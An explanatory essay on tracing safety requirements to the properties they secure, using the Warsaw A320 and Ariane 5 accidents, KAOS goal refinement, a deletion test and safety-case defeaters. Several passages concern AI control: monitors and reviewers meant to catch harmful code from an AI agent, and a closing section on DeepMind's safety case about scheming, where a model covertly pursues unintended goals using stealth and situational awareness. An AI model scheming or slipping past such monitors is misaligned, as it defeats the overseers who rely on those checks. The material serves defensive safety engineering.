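# Tracing safety requirements back to the property they were meant to secure

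## Properties, requirements and assumptions

Tracing a safety requirement means identifying the condition in the world that it is meant to secure. Engineers who build aircraft and medical devices have long kept records of these links. Developers of AI systems increasingly need them too, because much of their safety work takes the form of rules. For example, a company may forbid its staff to grade the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers (its chain of thought), so that the text remains an accurate guide to what the model is doing. It may also require a second person to review every change an AI agent makes to the company's software, to keep harmful code from reaching users.

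A reviewer will eventually find that someone broke one of these rules. For example, a training script may have graded the reasoning text for a few days, or forty changes may have gone out with one approval instead of two. Counting violations doesn't show whether anyone is less safe as a result, because the rule may have been the only protection users had, or another safeguard may have provided the same protection throughout. To find out which, the reviewer needs separate terms for the rule, its purpose and the facts that connect the two.

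### The basic terms

A safety property is a condition in the world that must hold for people to be safe. For a company that lets an AI agent write software, one such property is that no harmful code reaches users.

A requirement is a rule that binds a system or its operators in order to secure a safety property. One example is "a second engineer approves every change the agent makes". Some requirements are invariants, which must hold at every moment. "Training never grades the chain of thought" is an invariant, so grading a single batch violates it. "Engineers answer the monitor's alerts within a day on average" is not an invariant, because some answers can take longer than a day without violating it.

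An assumption is a statement about the world that must be true for a requirement to secure its property. Suppose a rule requires two approvals for every code change. The second approval protects users only if the engineer who gives it has read the code and would recognise harmful code. Neither condition is part of the rule, and both can fail even when every change has two approvals.

The other two terms concern whole systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A developer might write one to justify giving a new coding model to its own staff. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. AI control means measures, such as monitoring,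 isolation and review, that aim to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to cause harm. One such measure is a second program that reads each of the agent's commands and blocks the suspicious ones.

### How a rule secures a property

The standard account of how these pieces fit together comes from software engineering. In the early 1990s two researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, were working on formal methods for describing what a computer system should do. Zave recalls that they felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood some basic issues better, among them what it means to refine a requirement. Their answer, published in 1997 as *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, fits on one line:

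S, K ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which in the paper's sense is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world. K is domain knowledge, meaning facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the machine. S is the specification, which describes what the machine must do at the points where it touches the world. The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the paper's definitions, sorts the three by grammatical mood. K is in the indicative, which states facts. R and S are in the optative, which expresses wishes, but engineers can directly implement only S. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so one can deduce R from S and K together.

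*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example, writing E, for environment, in place of K. The passenger wants the car to stop at the floor. The controlling computer can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor, so whether the car stops there also depends on how the equipment behaves. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. If the computer cuts the motor the instant the sensor comes on, the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, and the passenger can step out. Now suppose that wear lets the car coast for 12 inches. The computer behaves as before, but the car stops almost 4 inches too high. S still holds, but K is now false and R is no longer met.

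Jackson uses "entails" to mean that R must follow from S and K with no further knowledge of the environment, so every fact the reasoning uses has to be stated in S or K. If a reviewer has to add a fact to get from the rule to the property, such as that the second engineer reads the code, that fact is an unwritten assumption.

The implication holds in only one direction, which matters a great deal when a rule is broken. If S and K are true, R is true. If S is false, the property R may have failed, or it may hold for some other reason.

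"Requirement" means different things in requirements engineering and AI safety. Zave and Jackson's R is a condition in the world, which corresponds to the safety property in the terms given above. The rules that AI developers call requirements correspond to S, and the assumptions belong in K. AI safety rules apply to people as well as machines, so S is broader here than Zave and Jackson intended.

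*From Worlds to Machines*, by the requirements engineer Axel van Lamsweerde, divides domain knowledge (K) into natural laws, which do not fail, and two kinds of assumption, which can. A hypothesis describes the conditions of use, for instance that nobody operates a car's handbrake below minus 50 degrees. An expectation describes what people will do, for instance that a driver who wants to set off will press the accelerator. The machine cannot enforce either kind. Van Lamsweerde uses the term "satisfaction argument" for the written reasoning from specifications and assumptions to the property, and he gives an example of how a bad assumption can look reasonable. A controller releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to leave. On a hot day the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, and the controller releases the brake on a parked car.

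Van Lamsweerde adds that engineers can negotiate or weaken a prescriptive statement, while a descriptive one is either true or false. For example, a manager can waive the second review for an urgent fix but can't change the fact that the first reviewer missed the bug.

### Lufthansa Flight 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The software logic that decided when the aircraft could brake worked as specified.

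An airliner slows down after landing with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles onto its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Fully extended spoilers or reversed engines could bring down an aircraft in flight, so the A320's designers locked both until the aircraft was on the ground. A computer cannot detect "on the ground" directly, just as Jackson's lift controller cannot detect the car directly, so the designers chose two signs to represent it. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) gives the thresholds. The spoilers would extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each, or if the wheels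 on both legs were turning faster than 72 knots. The reversers would work only if both shock absorbers were compressed. The crew could not override the lock.

Aircraft landing before Flight 2904 had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind that can make an aircraft lose lift close to the ground. Pilots who expect windshear often carry extra speed as a reserve, and the crew added 20 knots. The notes in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* explain that if the loss of lift never comes, the aircraft arrives fast and its wings keep producing lift. The wind had also shifted behind the aircraft, giving it a tailwind of 18 knots at touchdown, against an operating limit of 10.

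The aircraft landed in heavy rain, banked slightly to the right against the crosswind, and its right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds later, when the aircraft was 1,525 metres along. The spoilers and reversers then deployed, and the wheel brakes took hold about four seconds later. The report is inconsistent about the brakes, tying them to the 72-knot wheel speed in its history of the flight but giving them a separate trigger in its description of the braking system. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. The training captain in the right-hand seat died in the impact, and a passenger died from the fumes of the fire that followed.

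*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, by the aeronautical engineer Clive Leyman (1996), reconstructs the landing numerically to explain why the aircraft showed neither sign of having landed. Leyman estimated that at 149 knots, roughly the speed at which the nose wheel came down, the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight of just under 59 tonnes. That left about 9 tonnes on the wheels, too little to compress both legs, which took 12.6 tonnes. Even a level touchdown would have delayed the braking by about four seconds. The wheel-speed sign also failed, because the worn, lightly loaded tyres slid across the standing water instead of spinning up (aquaplaning). The excess speed undermined both signs, so the second was not an independent backup for the first.

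In Zave and Jackson's scheme, S is the locking logic and K is the assumption that the signs appear if and only if the aircraft is on the runway. Van Lamsweerde likewise suggests that the accident may have resulted from a false belief, that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. That belief concerns the wheel-speed sign; relying on the load sign requires a similar belief that a landed aircraft rests its weight on both legs.

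An "if and only if" combines two assumptions, and one of them failed at Warsaw. The first is that the signs appear only on the ground. Keeping the spoilers and reversers locked in flight depends on this assumption, and nothing in the accident contradicted it. The second is that an aircraft on the ground always shows the signs, which was false for nine seconds. The logic therefore still secured the safety property that these devices stay shut in the air, but it violated another, that a landed aircraft can brake.

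The false assumption was reasonable within limits. By Leyman's calculation, the logic would work at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots for windshear, which left 3 knots for gusts. Airbus's manual allowed 15, which left 8. Flight 2904 crossed the start of the runway about 29 knots fast. Somebody who knew only the locking logic could not have seen how close ordinary operations came to violating K, because the windshear allowance was in a flight manual.

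How much blame the logic deserves is debatable. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and listed the design of the braking system among the influences on them. Leyman's figures give some support to blaming the logic and some to blaming the crew. With the braking delay removed and nothing else changed, he has the aircraft stopping at 2,745 metres, just inside the runway. He gets about 2,350 metres for a landing without aquaplaning, and 2,225 for one flown within the airline's own speed and tailwind limits. He thought it unprofitable to pick out a single cause. Tracing the requirement doesn't depend on picking one, because the logic met its specification and the aircraft still could not brake.

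The proposed remedies change either S or K. The commission asked Airbus to study an emergency override, which would change the rule and rely on the crew's judgement to keep the devices shut in flight. Leyman had heard informally of two remedies that repair the assumption instead. Lufthansa was said to have advised its pilots to use less than full flap in extreme weather, and Airbus to have added logic that shed some lift at touchdown, so that a landed aircraft would again press on its wheels.

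### Compliance and safety come apart

People can follow or break a rule, and the property it is meant to secure can hold or fail either way, which gives four cases. Warsaw illustrates one of them, and a kitchen rule can illustrate the other three. The requirement is "roast the chicken for ninety minutes", and the safety property is that the meat reaches a safe temperature all the way through.

| | Property held | Property lost |
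|---|---|---|
| **Requirement met** | The chicken roasts for ninety minutes and cooks through. | Warsaw, 1993: the braking logic follows its specification, and a landed aircraft cannot brake for nine seconds. |
| **Requirement violated** | The cook takes the chicken out after seventy minutes, because a thermometer shows that it is done. | The cook takes the chicken out after forty minutes, and the guests eat undercooked meat. |

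The Warsaw accident's place in the table depends on which property the reviewer asks about. If the reviewer had asked whether the spoilers and reversers stayed shut in flight, the accident would belong in the top left cell.

A compliance audit will miss cases in the top right cell, because the rule was followed. A chicken that went into the oven half frozen would belong there too. So would the door lock in *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004), which opens to anyone who types a valid password. The lock keeps strangers out of an office where staff guard their passwords, but not out of a care home where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them, even though it meets the same specification in both places. AI-written software may put more systems in this position. Kang (2026), in *The World, the Machine, and the LLM*, applies Zave and Jackson's scheme to AI-generated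 code and warns of the unstated specifications and assumptions it carries.

A reviewer who has just found a broken rule knows that the case belongs in the bottom row, but not in which column. A good outcome on the day is weak evidence, because the bottom left cell includes both a cook who used a thermometer and one who guessed and got lucky. The reviewer needs to find out whether anything else secured the property when the rule was broken.

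A safety requirement can be load-bearing, redundant or a stand-in for the property it was meant to secure. It is load-bearing if the remaining safeguards don't secure the property without it. For example, a second review of an AI agent's code is load-bearing in a company where nothing else would catch a harmful change. A requirement is redundant if removing it leaves the property secure but with less margin against a further failure, as when an automated monitor reliably catches the same harmful changes. The same rule can therefore be redundant in one company and load-bearing in another, and it can become load-bearing when a company switches its monitor off. A requirement is a stand-in if it only approximated the property and adds nothing once something else secures it. A recipe's ninety-minute cooking time, for example, stands in for a temperature, so a cook with a reliable thermometer can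 ignore the time.

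## Recording what each requirement is for

To tell whether a safety property depended on a broken rule, a reviewer has to know which property the rule was meant to secure. By the time someone breaks the rule, the people who wrote it may have left or may remember its purpose differently. Engineers therefore try to record the purpose while they still know it, in a form that others can follow later. They call the ability to follow such records traceability.

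### Trace links

In a widely cited definition, the software engineers Orlena Gotel and Anthony Finkelstein described requirements traceability as "the ability to describe and follow the life of a requirement", forwards and backwards, from its origins to its use. Torkar, Gorschek and colleagues, in *Requirements traceability state-of-the-art*, credit the pair's 1994 paper with dividing that life at the point where a requirement enters the specification. Tracing back from that point leads to the requirement's origins, such as the people who asked for it, business rules or earlier documents, while tracing forward leads to the design, code and tests.

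A company might require a second engineer to approve every change an AI agent makes. The backward trace from this rule might lead to a risk assessment that lists harmful code as a danger to users, and the forward trace to a repository setting that blocks any change with fewer than two approvals. An auditor checking whether the company follows the rule needs the forward trace, while a reviewer who already knows that someone broke it needs the backward one.

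Seater (2009), in *Building Dependability Arguments for Software Intensive Systems*, describes the backward direction as asking which system requirements a component helps to enforce and which of its properties those requirements rely on. Seater observes that automated code checking typically establishes whether a program might violate its specification, without considering why the specification is important.

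Trace links help people who maintain software. Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed ran a controlled experiment in which 71 participants redid real maintenance tasks on two existing programs, with links for only half of the tasks. Mäder (2015), in *The benefits of traceability during software implementation*, reports that participants with links worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. Antony, in *Requirements Traceability When Maintaining Software*, gives the figures behind those percentages. Four tasks came from GanttProject, which schedules projects, and four from iTrust, which keeps medical records. Over 461 solutions, the links cut the average time from 889 seconds to 678 and raised the share of correct solutions from 50% to 74%.

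The tasks were bug fixes and changes to features, and the links helped by taking participants to the relevant code. Nobody had to judge whether a broken safety rule mattered. The experiment suggests that a safety reviewer with links would find the affected code sooner, but not that the reviewer would make a better judgment. Mäder also reports a follow-up study of open-source projects, which related the links available for each component to its number of defects and concluded that traceability improves quality. That evidence is weaker, because teams that keep good links may be careful in other ways.

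One participant in the experiment sometimes found the links confusing and wanted comments on them. A safety reviewer has more reason to want them, because the reviewer's verdict depends on why the two items are linked.

### What a satisfaction argument adds

A bare link between a requirement and a property shows only that the two are related. Suppose a company's traceability table links "a second engineer approves every change" to "no harmful code reaches users". The entry would look the same if the approval were the users' only protection, one of three protections, or a leftover from an older process. A reviewer who finds the rule broken can see from the table which property to worry about, but not whether that property still holds.

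*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) describes a small program in which a value depends on a function but a property of that value does not. At each step the program computes a number with some function f and adds its absolute value to a running total that starts at zero. A tool that follows dependencies through the code will link the total to f. But the total never goes negative, whatever f computes, because the program only adds numbers that are zero or more. A fault in f can therefore make the total wrong without making it negative.

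Tools that recover missing links have the same limitation. *Enhancing Requirements Traceability Link Recovery* (2026) describes the traditional approach, which compares the wording of a requirement with that of other documents. One of its examples pairs the requirement "All sensitive operations must be authenticated" with a description of how users log in by typing a code sent to their phone. A close match in wording would show that both concern authentication, but not whether the login covers every sensitive operation. *Leveraging Transformer-based Language Models to Automate Requirements Satisfaction Assessment* (2023) treats deciding whether the linked items fully satisfy a requirement as a separate, harder task, and notes that researchers have given it very little attention.

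A satisfaction argument supplies the missing reasoning. In *Exploring the Impact of Software Requirements on System-Wide Goals*, Lockerbie, Maiden and colleagues (2012) report needing one while modelling air traffic systems. Their diagrams linked tasks to the goals they were supposed to achieve. When analysts discussed a link, they also listed many assumptions that had to be true for the task to achieve the goal, but the diagrams had no convenient place for them. Lockerbie and colleagues therefore attached a satisfaction argument to the set of links leading to each goal.

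Drawing on earlier work by the requirements engineer Jeremy Dick, they use such an argument to examine whether the linked items and assumptions are together enough to achieve the goal (sufficiency) and whether the goal needs each of them (necessity). A reviewer dealing with a broken rule mainly wants to know about necessity, but also has to check sufficiency, because restoring the rule won't secure the property if the full set of rules never did.

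### Refining goals

Engineers can chain satisfaction arguments so that the conclusion of one becomes a premise of the next. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a well-developed method for doing this. In *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security*, van Lamsweerde presents it as the result of more than fifteen years of work.

In KAOS, a goal is something that the software and its surroundings should achieve together. Engineers find more general goals by asking why anyone wants a goal, and more specific ones by asking how the system will achieve it. They stop refining a goal once a single person, device or program can be responsible for it. An AND-refinement breaks a goal into subgoals that jointly achieve it, while an OR-refinement lists alternative ways to achieve it.

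van Lamsweerde and Letier (2003), in *From Object Orientation to Goal Orientation*, apply the method to the emergency cooling of a nuclear power plant. The plant should start safety injection when it loses coolant. The control software cannot observe a loss of coolant, but it can read the water pressure. The goal therefore has an AND-refinement into a fact about the plant, that it has lost coolant if and only if the pressure is below a set point, and a subgoal for the software, that the injection signal is on if and only if the pressure is below that point.

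A second goal is to keep the signal off during a normal start-up or cool-down, even if the pressure is low. The software cannot detect these phases, so one solution is to give an operator two buttons, one to block injection when such a phase begins and one to reset it when the phase ends. The software has to respond to the buttons, and the operator has to press them at the right times.

Suppose a reviewer discovers that an operator forgot to press reset after a start-up. The refinement shows that the software went on blocking injection, so a loss of coolant would not have triggered it. Injection depended on the operator following the instruction to press reset, although that instruction might have looked like a minor step in a list of duties.

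KAOS can also record purposes in more detail. In van Lamsweerde's specification of a train's door controller, each condition for opening the doors is labeled with the goal it serves. The measured speed must be zero so that the doors stay closed while the train moves, and the train must be at a platform so that entry and exit are safe. If the doors open while the train is stopped in a tunnel, the reviewer can see which of the two goals was violated.

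Van Lamsweerde gives three conditions for a correct AND-refinement. In these conditions, G is the parent goal, G1 to Gn are its subgoals, and Dom is the set of known facts about the domain. ⊨ means "entails", like Zave and Jackson's ⊢, and ⊭ means "does not entail".

{G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊨ G

{G1, …, Gn, Dom} ⊭ false

{G1, …, Gn, Dom} without Gi ⊭ G, for each i from 1 to n

A refinement is complete when the subgoals and the domain facts together guarantee the parent goal. Van Lamsweerde gives an example of an incomplete refinement, where the parent goal is that a train moves on to the next section of track. The two subgoals were that the train moves on when its signal shows "go", and that the signal eventually shows "go". A checking tool found a sequence of events that satisfied both subgoals, but in which the train rolled back to the previous section before the signal changed and never moved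 on. The refinement needed a third subgoal, that the train waits where it is until the signal shows "go".

The middle line is the consistency condition, which requires that the subgoals and facts do not contradict each other. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so a contradictory set of subgoals would pass the completeness check for every goal, including ones the system cannot achieve.

The bottom line is minimality: the guarantee fails if the engineer drops any one of the subgoals.

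### The deletion test

Minimality suggests a way to test whether a single requirement is needed. An analyst lists every requirement and assumption in force, removes the requirement in question, and checks whether the rest still entail the safety property. If they don't, the requirement is needed to secure that property.

Deleting a requirement goes further than most violations because it lets people ignore the rule completely. If the property still holds without the requirement, it also holds after any lesser breach, such as making forty changes with one approval. If it doesn't hold, a breach removed the guarantee but didn't necessarily cause harm. The reviewer would have to look at the forty changes to find out whether any were harmful.

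Ghassabani and colleagues turned the test into a procedure for software models. The simplest version removes elements one at a time and tries to prove the property again after each removal. If the proof fails, the element goes back in. After one pass through the model, the remaining elements form a minimal set. They point out that this procedure is slow and may never finish, because no general method can decide whether a property holds. Their faster algorithm identifies which parts of the model the existing proof used.

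A small example shows how the test works when a system has alternatives. A company lets an AI agent write software, and wants the property P, that no harmful change reaches users. It has these safeguards:

- A: every change goes through the company's release system.
- B: a second engineer reviews every change in the release system and rejects the harmful ones.
- C: an automated monitor reads every change in the release system and blocks the harmful ones.

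Satisfying both A and the subgoal "the release system stops every harmful change" is enough to satisfy P (an AND-refinement). Satisfying either B or C is enough to satisfy that subgoal (an OR-refinement).

| Deleted | Remaining | Does P still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | No. The agent could publish a change directly, without the engineer or the monitor seeing it. |
| B | A and C | Yes. The monitor blocks harmful changes. |
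| C | A and B | Yes. The engineer rejects harmful changes. |
| B and C | A | No. Nothing stops a harmful change in the release system. |

Requirement A is necessary for the safety property. Either B or C can be removed as long as the other stays, so a reviewer who finds both broken must remove them together when checking whether the property still holds. Removing them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither failure matters.

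The test also applies to assumptions. If reviewers cannot recognise harmful code, B fails even though nobody has broken a rule, and only the monitor protects users.

The result depends on which safeguards were working at the time. Ghassabani and colleagues prove that adding elements to a set that secures a property never stops the set from securing it. A load-bearing requirement therefore remains load-bearing however many other safeguards fail, but a requirement that passes the deletion test now may not pass it after another safeguard fails. If the monitor was off during the week of the forty changes, the reviewer has to start from A and B, and B is then load-bearing.

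The test identifies load-bearing requirements, but it cannot distinguish a redundant requirement from a stand-in because it checks only whether an entailment holds, not how much margin a redundant requirement provides.

### How the test can mislead

The deletion test covers only written assumptions. Seater gives the example of a chemical engineer who specifies the software for an automatic valve but leaves out a rule every chemical engineer takes for granted, that input valves should close before output valves. The programmer then delivers software that meets the specification but not the rule. Such an omission can make the remaining safeguards look sufficient when they aren't. For instance, C secures P only if the monitor reads the same version that users receive. If that assumption isn't written down, people won't think to check it before excusing a missed review.

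KAOS offers a partial remedy. Van Lamsweerde warns that the goals engineers write early on are often too ideal, and recommends deliberately searching for obstacles, which are conditions under which a goal fails. The engineer negates the goal, works out what could cause the negation to hold, and rates each possibility by likelihood and severity. One such obstacle is the nuclear operator forgetting to press reset. The search can reduce the number of missing assumptions, but it can't show that none are left, because it also depends on what the engineer knows about the domain.

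When safeguards work only most of the time, they can't guarantee that no harmful change reaches users. The deletion test then has no guarantee to start from, so the company has to restate the property as a rate. Suppose the monitor misses one harmful change in 50 and the engineer misses one in 20. If their misses are independent, one harmful change in 1,000 gets past both. If the target is at most one in 500, removing either safeguard breaks it, so both are load-bearing, but if the target is at most one in 10, either could be removed. Because the result depends on the target, someone who sets the target after a violation can choose whether the violated requirement counts as load-bearing.

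Reasons written afterwards are a problem even when no probabilities are involved. Since P follows from A and B and also from A and C, the company has two valid satisfaction arguments. Ghassabani and colleagues also note that a system can have more than one, although some engineers speak of "the satisfaction argument". A team that has just skipped its reviews will prefer the argument that relies on the monitor. That argument may be sound, but if the company had always relied on its reviewers, it may never have checked how well the monitor works. The reviewer should ask for evidence that the monitor was running and effective at the time.

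AI tools can now generate many such reasons. In *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (2026), one language model generates a case for linking certain code files to a requirement, another generates a case against, and a third evaluates the debate. The prompts require a justification from both sides. Such a justification can help a reviewer find the right file, but it is an argument for a link the model proposed, not evidence of what the original engineers had in mind.

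### Ariane 5 Flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence, broke up and exploded. The failure began in software that the rocket did not need. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the requirement behind that software back more than ten years, to earlier models of Ariane.

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Before launch, it has to align itself by finding the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4, the system entered flight mode nine seconds before the end of the countdown. If alignment had ended then and the countdown had stopped in the next few seconds, a new alignment would have taken 45 minutes or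 more, and the rocket might have missed a short launch window. The engineers therefore let the alignment function run for 50 seconds after flight mode began, which gave the ground equipment time to regain control. The feature proved useful once, in 1989.

On Ariane 4, the launch team needed this requirement for a quick restart. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence, so the requirement served no purpose there. Van Lamsweerde calls a requirement "pertinent" if some satisfaction argument uses it, and on Ariane 5 this one no longer was. The project kept it anyway for "commonality" between the two rockets. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that had worked well on Ariane 4.

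The function therefore kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so one of the function's internal values, the horizontal bias, rose far higher than on the older rocket. The software converted that value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, so the conversion caused an error.

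The specification required the reference system to shut down its processor after any such error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup could take over. But the backup ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then received diagnostic data from the failed system, treated them as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow, and the aerodynamic loads tore it apart.

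The deletion test shows what a system loses when a requirement is removed, but not what the code can do if it stays. An engineer who ran the test on Ariane 5 would have concluded, correctly, that the alignment requirement served no purpose after lift-off, but would have been wrong to infer that the alignment code was harmless. Unlike an extra premise in logic, which never overturns a conclusion, an extra function on a rocket can disable functions that the rocket needs. The alignment code depended on the horizontal bias staying small during early flight, which was true of Ariane 4 and false of Ariane 5. Engineers can catch this kind of problem by searching for obstacles, asking whether anything the leftover code might do could defeat a goal that still matters.

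Breaking the requirement would have been safer than following it, because the failed conversion would never have run if the alignment function had been switched off at lift-off. The Board's first recommendation was to switch it off then and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it.

The Board also looked at why the conversion had no protection against an oversized value. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the reference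 system's specification. The source code did not refer to any justification for the choice. The partners had agreed on the assumption, but the volume of documents hid it from outside reviewers.

The same Board praised the completeness and traceability of the programme's documents, so better links alone might not have saved the rocket. Even a note of the alignment function's original purpose might not have been enough, since the project seems to have kept the function deliberately. A written limit on the horizontal bias, checked against the Ariane 5 trajectory, would have been more likely to prevent the failure. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes steps in this direction, such as identifying every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it would receive, and giving justification documents the same attention as code. The Board also wanted outside reviewers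 to consider "the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made".

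## Finding how far a broken step spreads through a safety case

A safety case combines many satisfaction arguments and attaches evidence to them. A reviewer who finds a broken step in a large case can't simply apply the deletion test to all of it, because many steps rest on tests and judgment instead of proof. A more practical method is to start at the broken step and follow the claims that depend on it to see how far the problem spreads.

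### The parts of a safety case

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with a claim about the whole system at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Two common notations, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), have different names for much the same parts.

| Purpose | Name in CAE | Closest name in GSN | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
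| States what should be true | Claim | Goal | The control system is safe. |
| Breaks a claim into smaller ones | Argument | Strategy | Deal with each hazard in turn. |
| Supports a claim with facts | Evidence | Solution | A calculation of how often a hazard will occur |
| Gives the reason a step is valid | Side-claim, or warrant | Assumption or justification | The engineers found every hazard. |

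These examples are based on a computerised control system in Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, which has three known hazards. Its engineers have ruled out one by mathematical proof, and have calculated that the other two have yearly probabilities below one in a million and one in a thousand. These results show that the system is safe, provided the list of hazards is complete. If there were a fourth hazard, all three results could be true and the top claim, that the system is safe, could still be false.

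The statement that the list is complete is a side-claim. Without it, the tree has the same weakness as a table of bare trace links.

### Defeaters

A defeater can attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and reasoning gaps as examples.

Suppose a company claims that its automated monitor catches nearly all the harmful changes an AI agent makes to the company's software. Its evidence is a test in which the monitor caught 98 of 100 harmful changes that engineers had planted.

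- An audit of last month's changes finds that the monitor missed half of the harmful ones. This attacks the claim.
- Someone discovers that the test used a different version of the monitor. This attacks the evidence.
- The test was sound, but the planted changes were much cruder than those a capable agent would write. This attacks the inference.

Only the audit gives the company a reason to think the claim is false. The other two discoveries take away its reason for believing the claim, but the monitor may still be as good as the company thought.

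A broken rule usually casts doubt on a claim near the bottom of a safety case. If the case includes the claim "two engineers review every change", forty changes with only one approval each show that it is false. The reviewer then has to work out how this affects the claims above it.

### Following the damage

Kelly and McDermid developed a procedure for this after discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, who found it hard to trace the indirect effects of a change through long written safety cases. The procedure has five steps:

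1. Recognise that something has challenged the safety case, such as a new regulation, a design change or a surprising failure.
2. Find the element of the tree that it challenges, and put a cross through it.
3. Follow the links from that element to everything the challenge could affect.
4. Choose a repair, and check whether it would damage anything else.
5. Work down from the highest damaged claim, restoring each one until they all rest on evidence again.

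The demonstration uses a nuclear reactor's control system, which has to respond within five seconds. The safety case gives two figures for the slowest response, 2.7 seconds from an analysis of the code and 2.4 seconds from timing tests. When a flaw is discovered in the analysis tool, the engineer crosses out the analysis results and then the 2.7-second claim that rests on them. The damage can stop at the next claim up, that the system always responds within five seconds, because the tests also support that claim and leave a wide margin.

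The decision to stop depends on another claim in the case, that the design is simple enough for either tests or code analysis to determine the slowest response. Without that claim, 2.4 seconds would only be the slowest response measured, and the five-second claim would be in doubt too.

Kelly and McDermid say that the engineer could accept the damage but would be left with a weaker argument. The code analysis was therefore redundant support. They think the best repair is probably to rerun the analysis on a corrected tool. If the new result were 2.9 seconds, the engineer would restate the claim about the analysis result and leave the five-second claim unchanged.

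Damage can also spread downwards, because crossing out an assumption puts in doubt every claim below the point where the case introduces it. One of Kelly and McDermid's examples is a warning buzzer in British trains. The safety argument depends on the assumption that drivers will respond to the buzzer, although this may never have been written down. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it without thinking. Every claim that relies on their response is then in doubt, even though the buzzer still works as designed.

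These rules deliberately pick out everything that a challenge could affect, and an engineer then decides which effects are real. If the engineer wrongly decides that a claim is unaffected, nobody will look at the claims above it. Kelly and McDermid therefore suggest writing the reasons for such decisions on the diagram. Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater, which records its severity, the part of the system it affects, any reason for dismissing it, the evidence that a remedy works and the risk that remains. They based the card on a survey of 46 papers, but have tried it in only two case studies.

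The procedure can't follow a dependency that is missing from the diagram. For example, engineers may take the numbers for a calculation from a study of how components fail. An error in the study then carries into the calculation, but a GSN diagram shows no link between them, only links from each to the claims it supports. Kelly and McDermid advise engineers to work out such effects before following the links in the diagram.

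### Steps that need every sub-claim

How far damage spreads depends largely on how a claim's supports combine. Some claims need every sub-claim to hold, as in the AND-refinements in KAOS. The control system is safe only if its engineers have dealt with all three hazards, so damage to any one of those sub-claims also damages the top-level claim. Other claims have several separate supports, as in OR-refinements, and hold as long as one support does. The code analysis and the timing tests were meant to be separate supports of this kind.

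The two kinds of step can look alike on a diagram. Kelly and McDermid describe the control system's top claim as having two "legs". One is that the engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards, and the other is that they developed the software to a suitable standard. But a careful development process doesn't show that the hazards are under control, so the top claim would be unsupported without the first leg. A reviewer who wants to rely on a remaining leg has to check that it is sufficient without the damaged one.

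### The review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm inside the company: stealth on a par with the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about its own deployment and oversight and being able to use them. DeepMind then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, which was enough for its case because severe harm would require both.

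*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument, each working about one day a week for three months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they began and could comment on a draft. Each reviewer first read the case alone, to avoid groupthink. The team then checked the argument against the rules of CAE, drew up its own model of the system and list of routes to harm, and weighed the evidence. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters at every step, and criticised each other's findings. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter authors' bias towards showing that it is safe.

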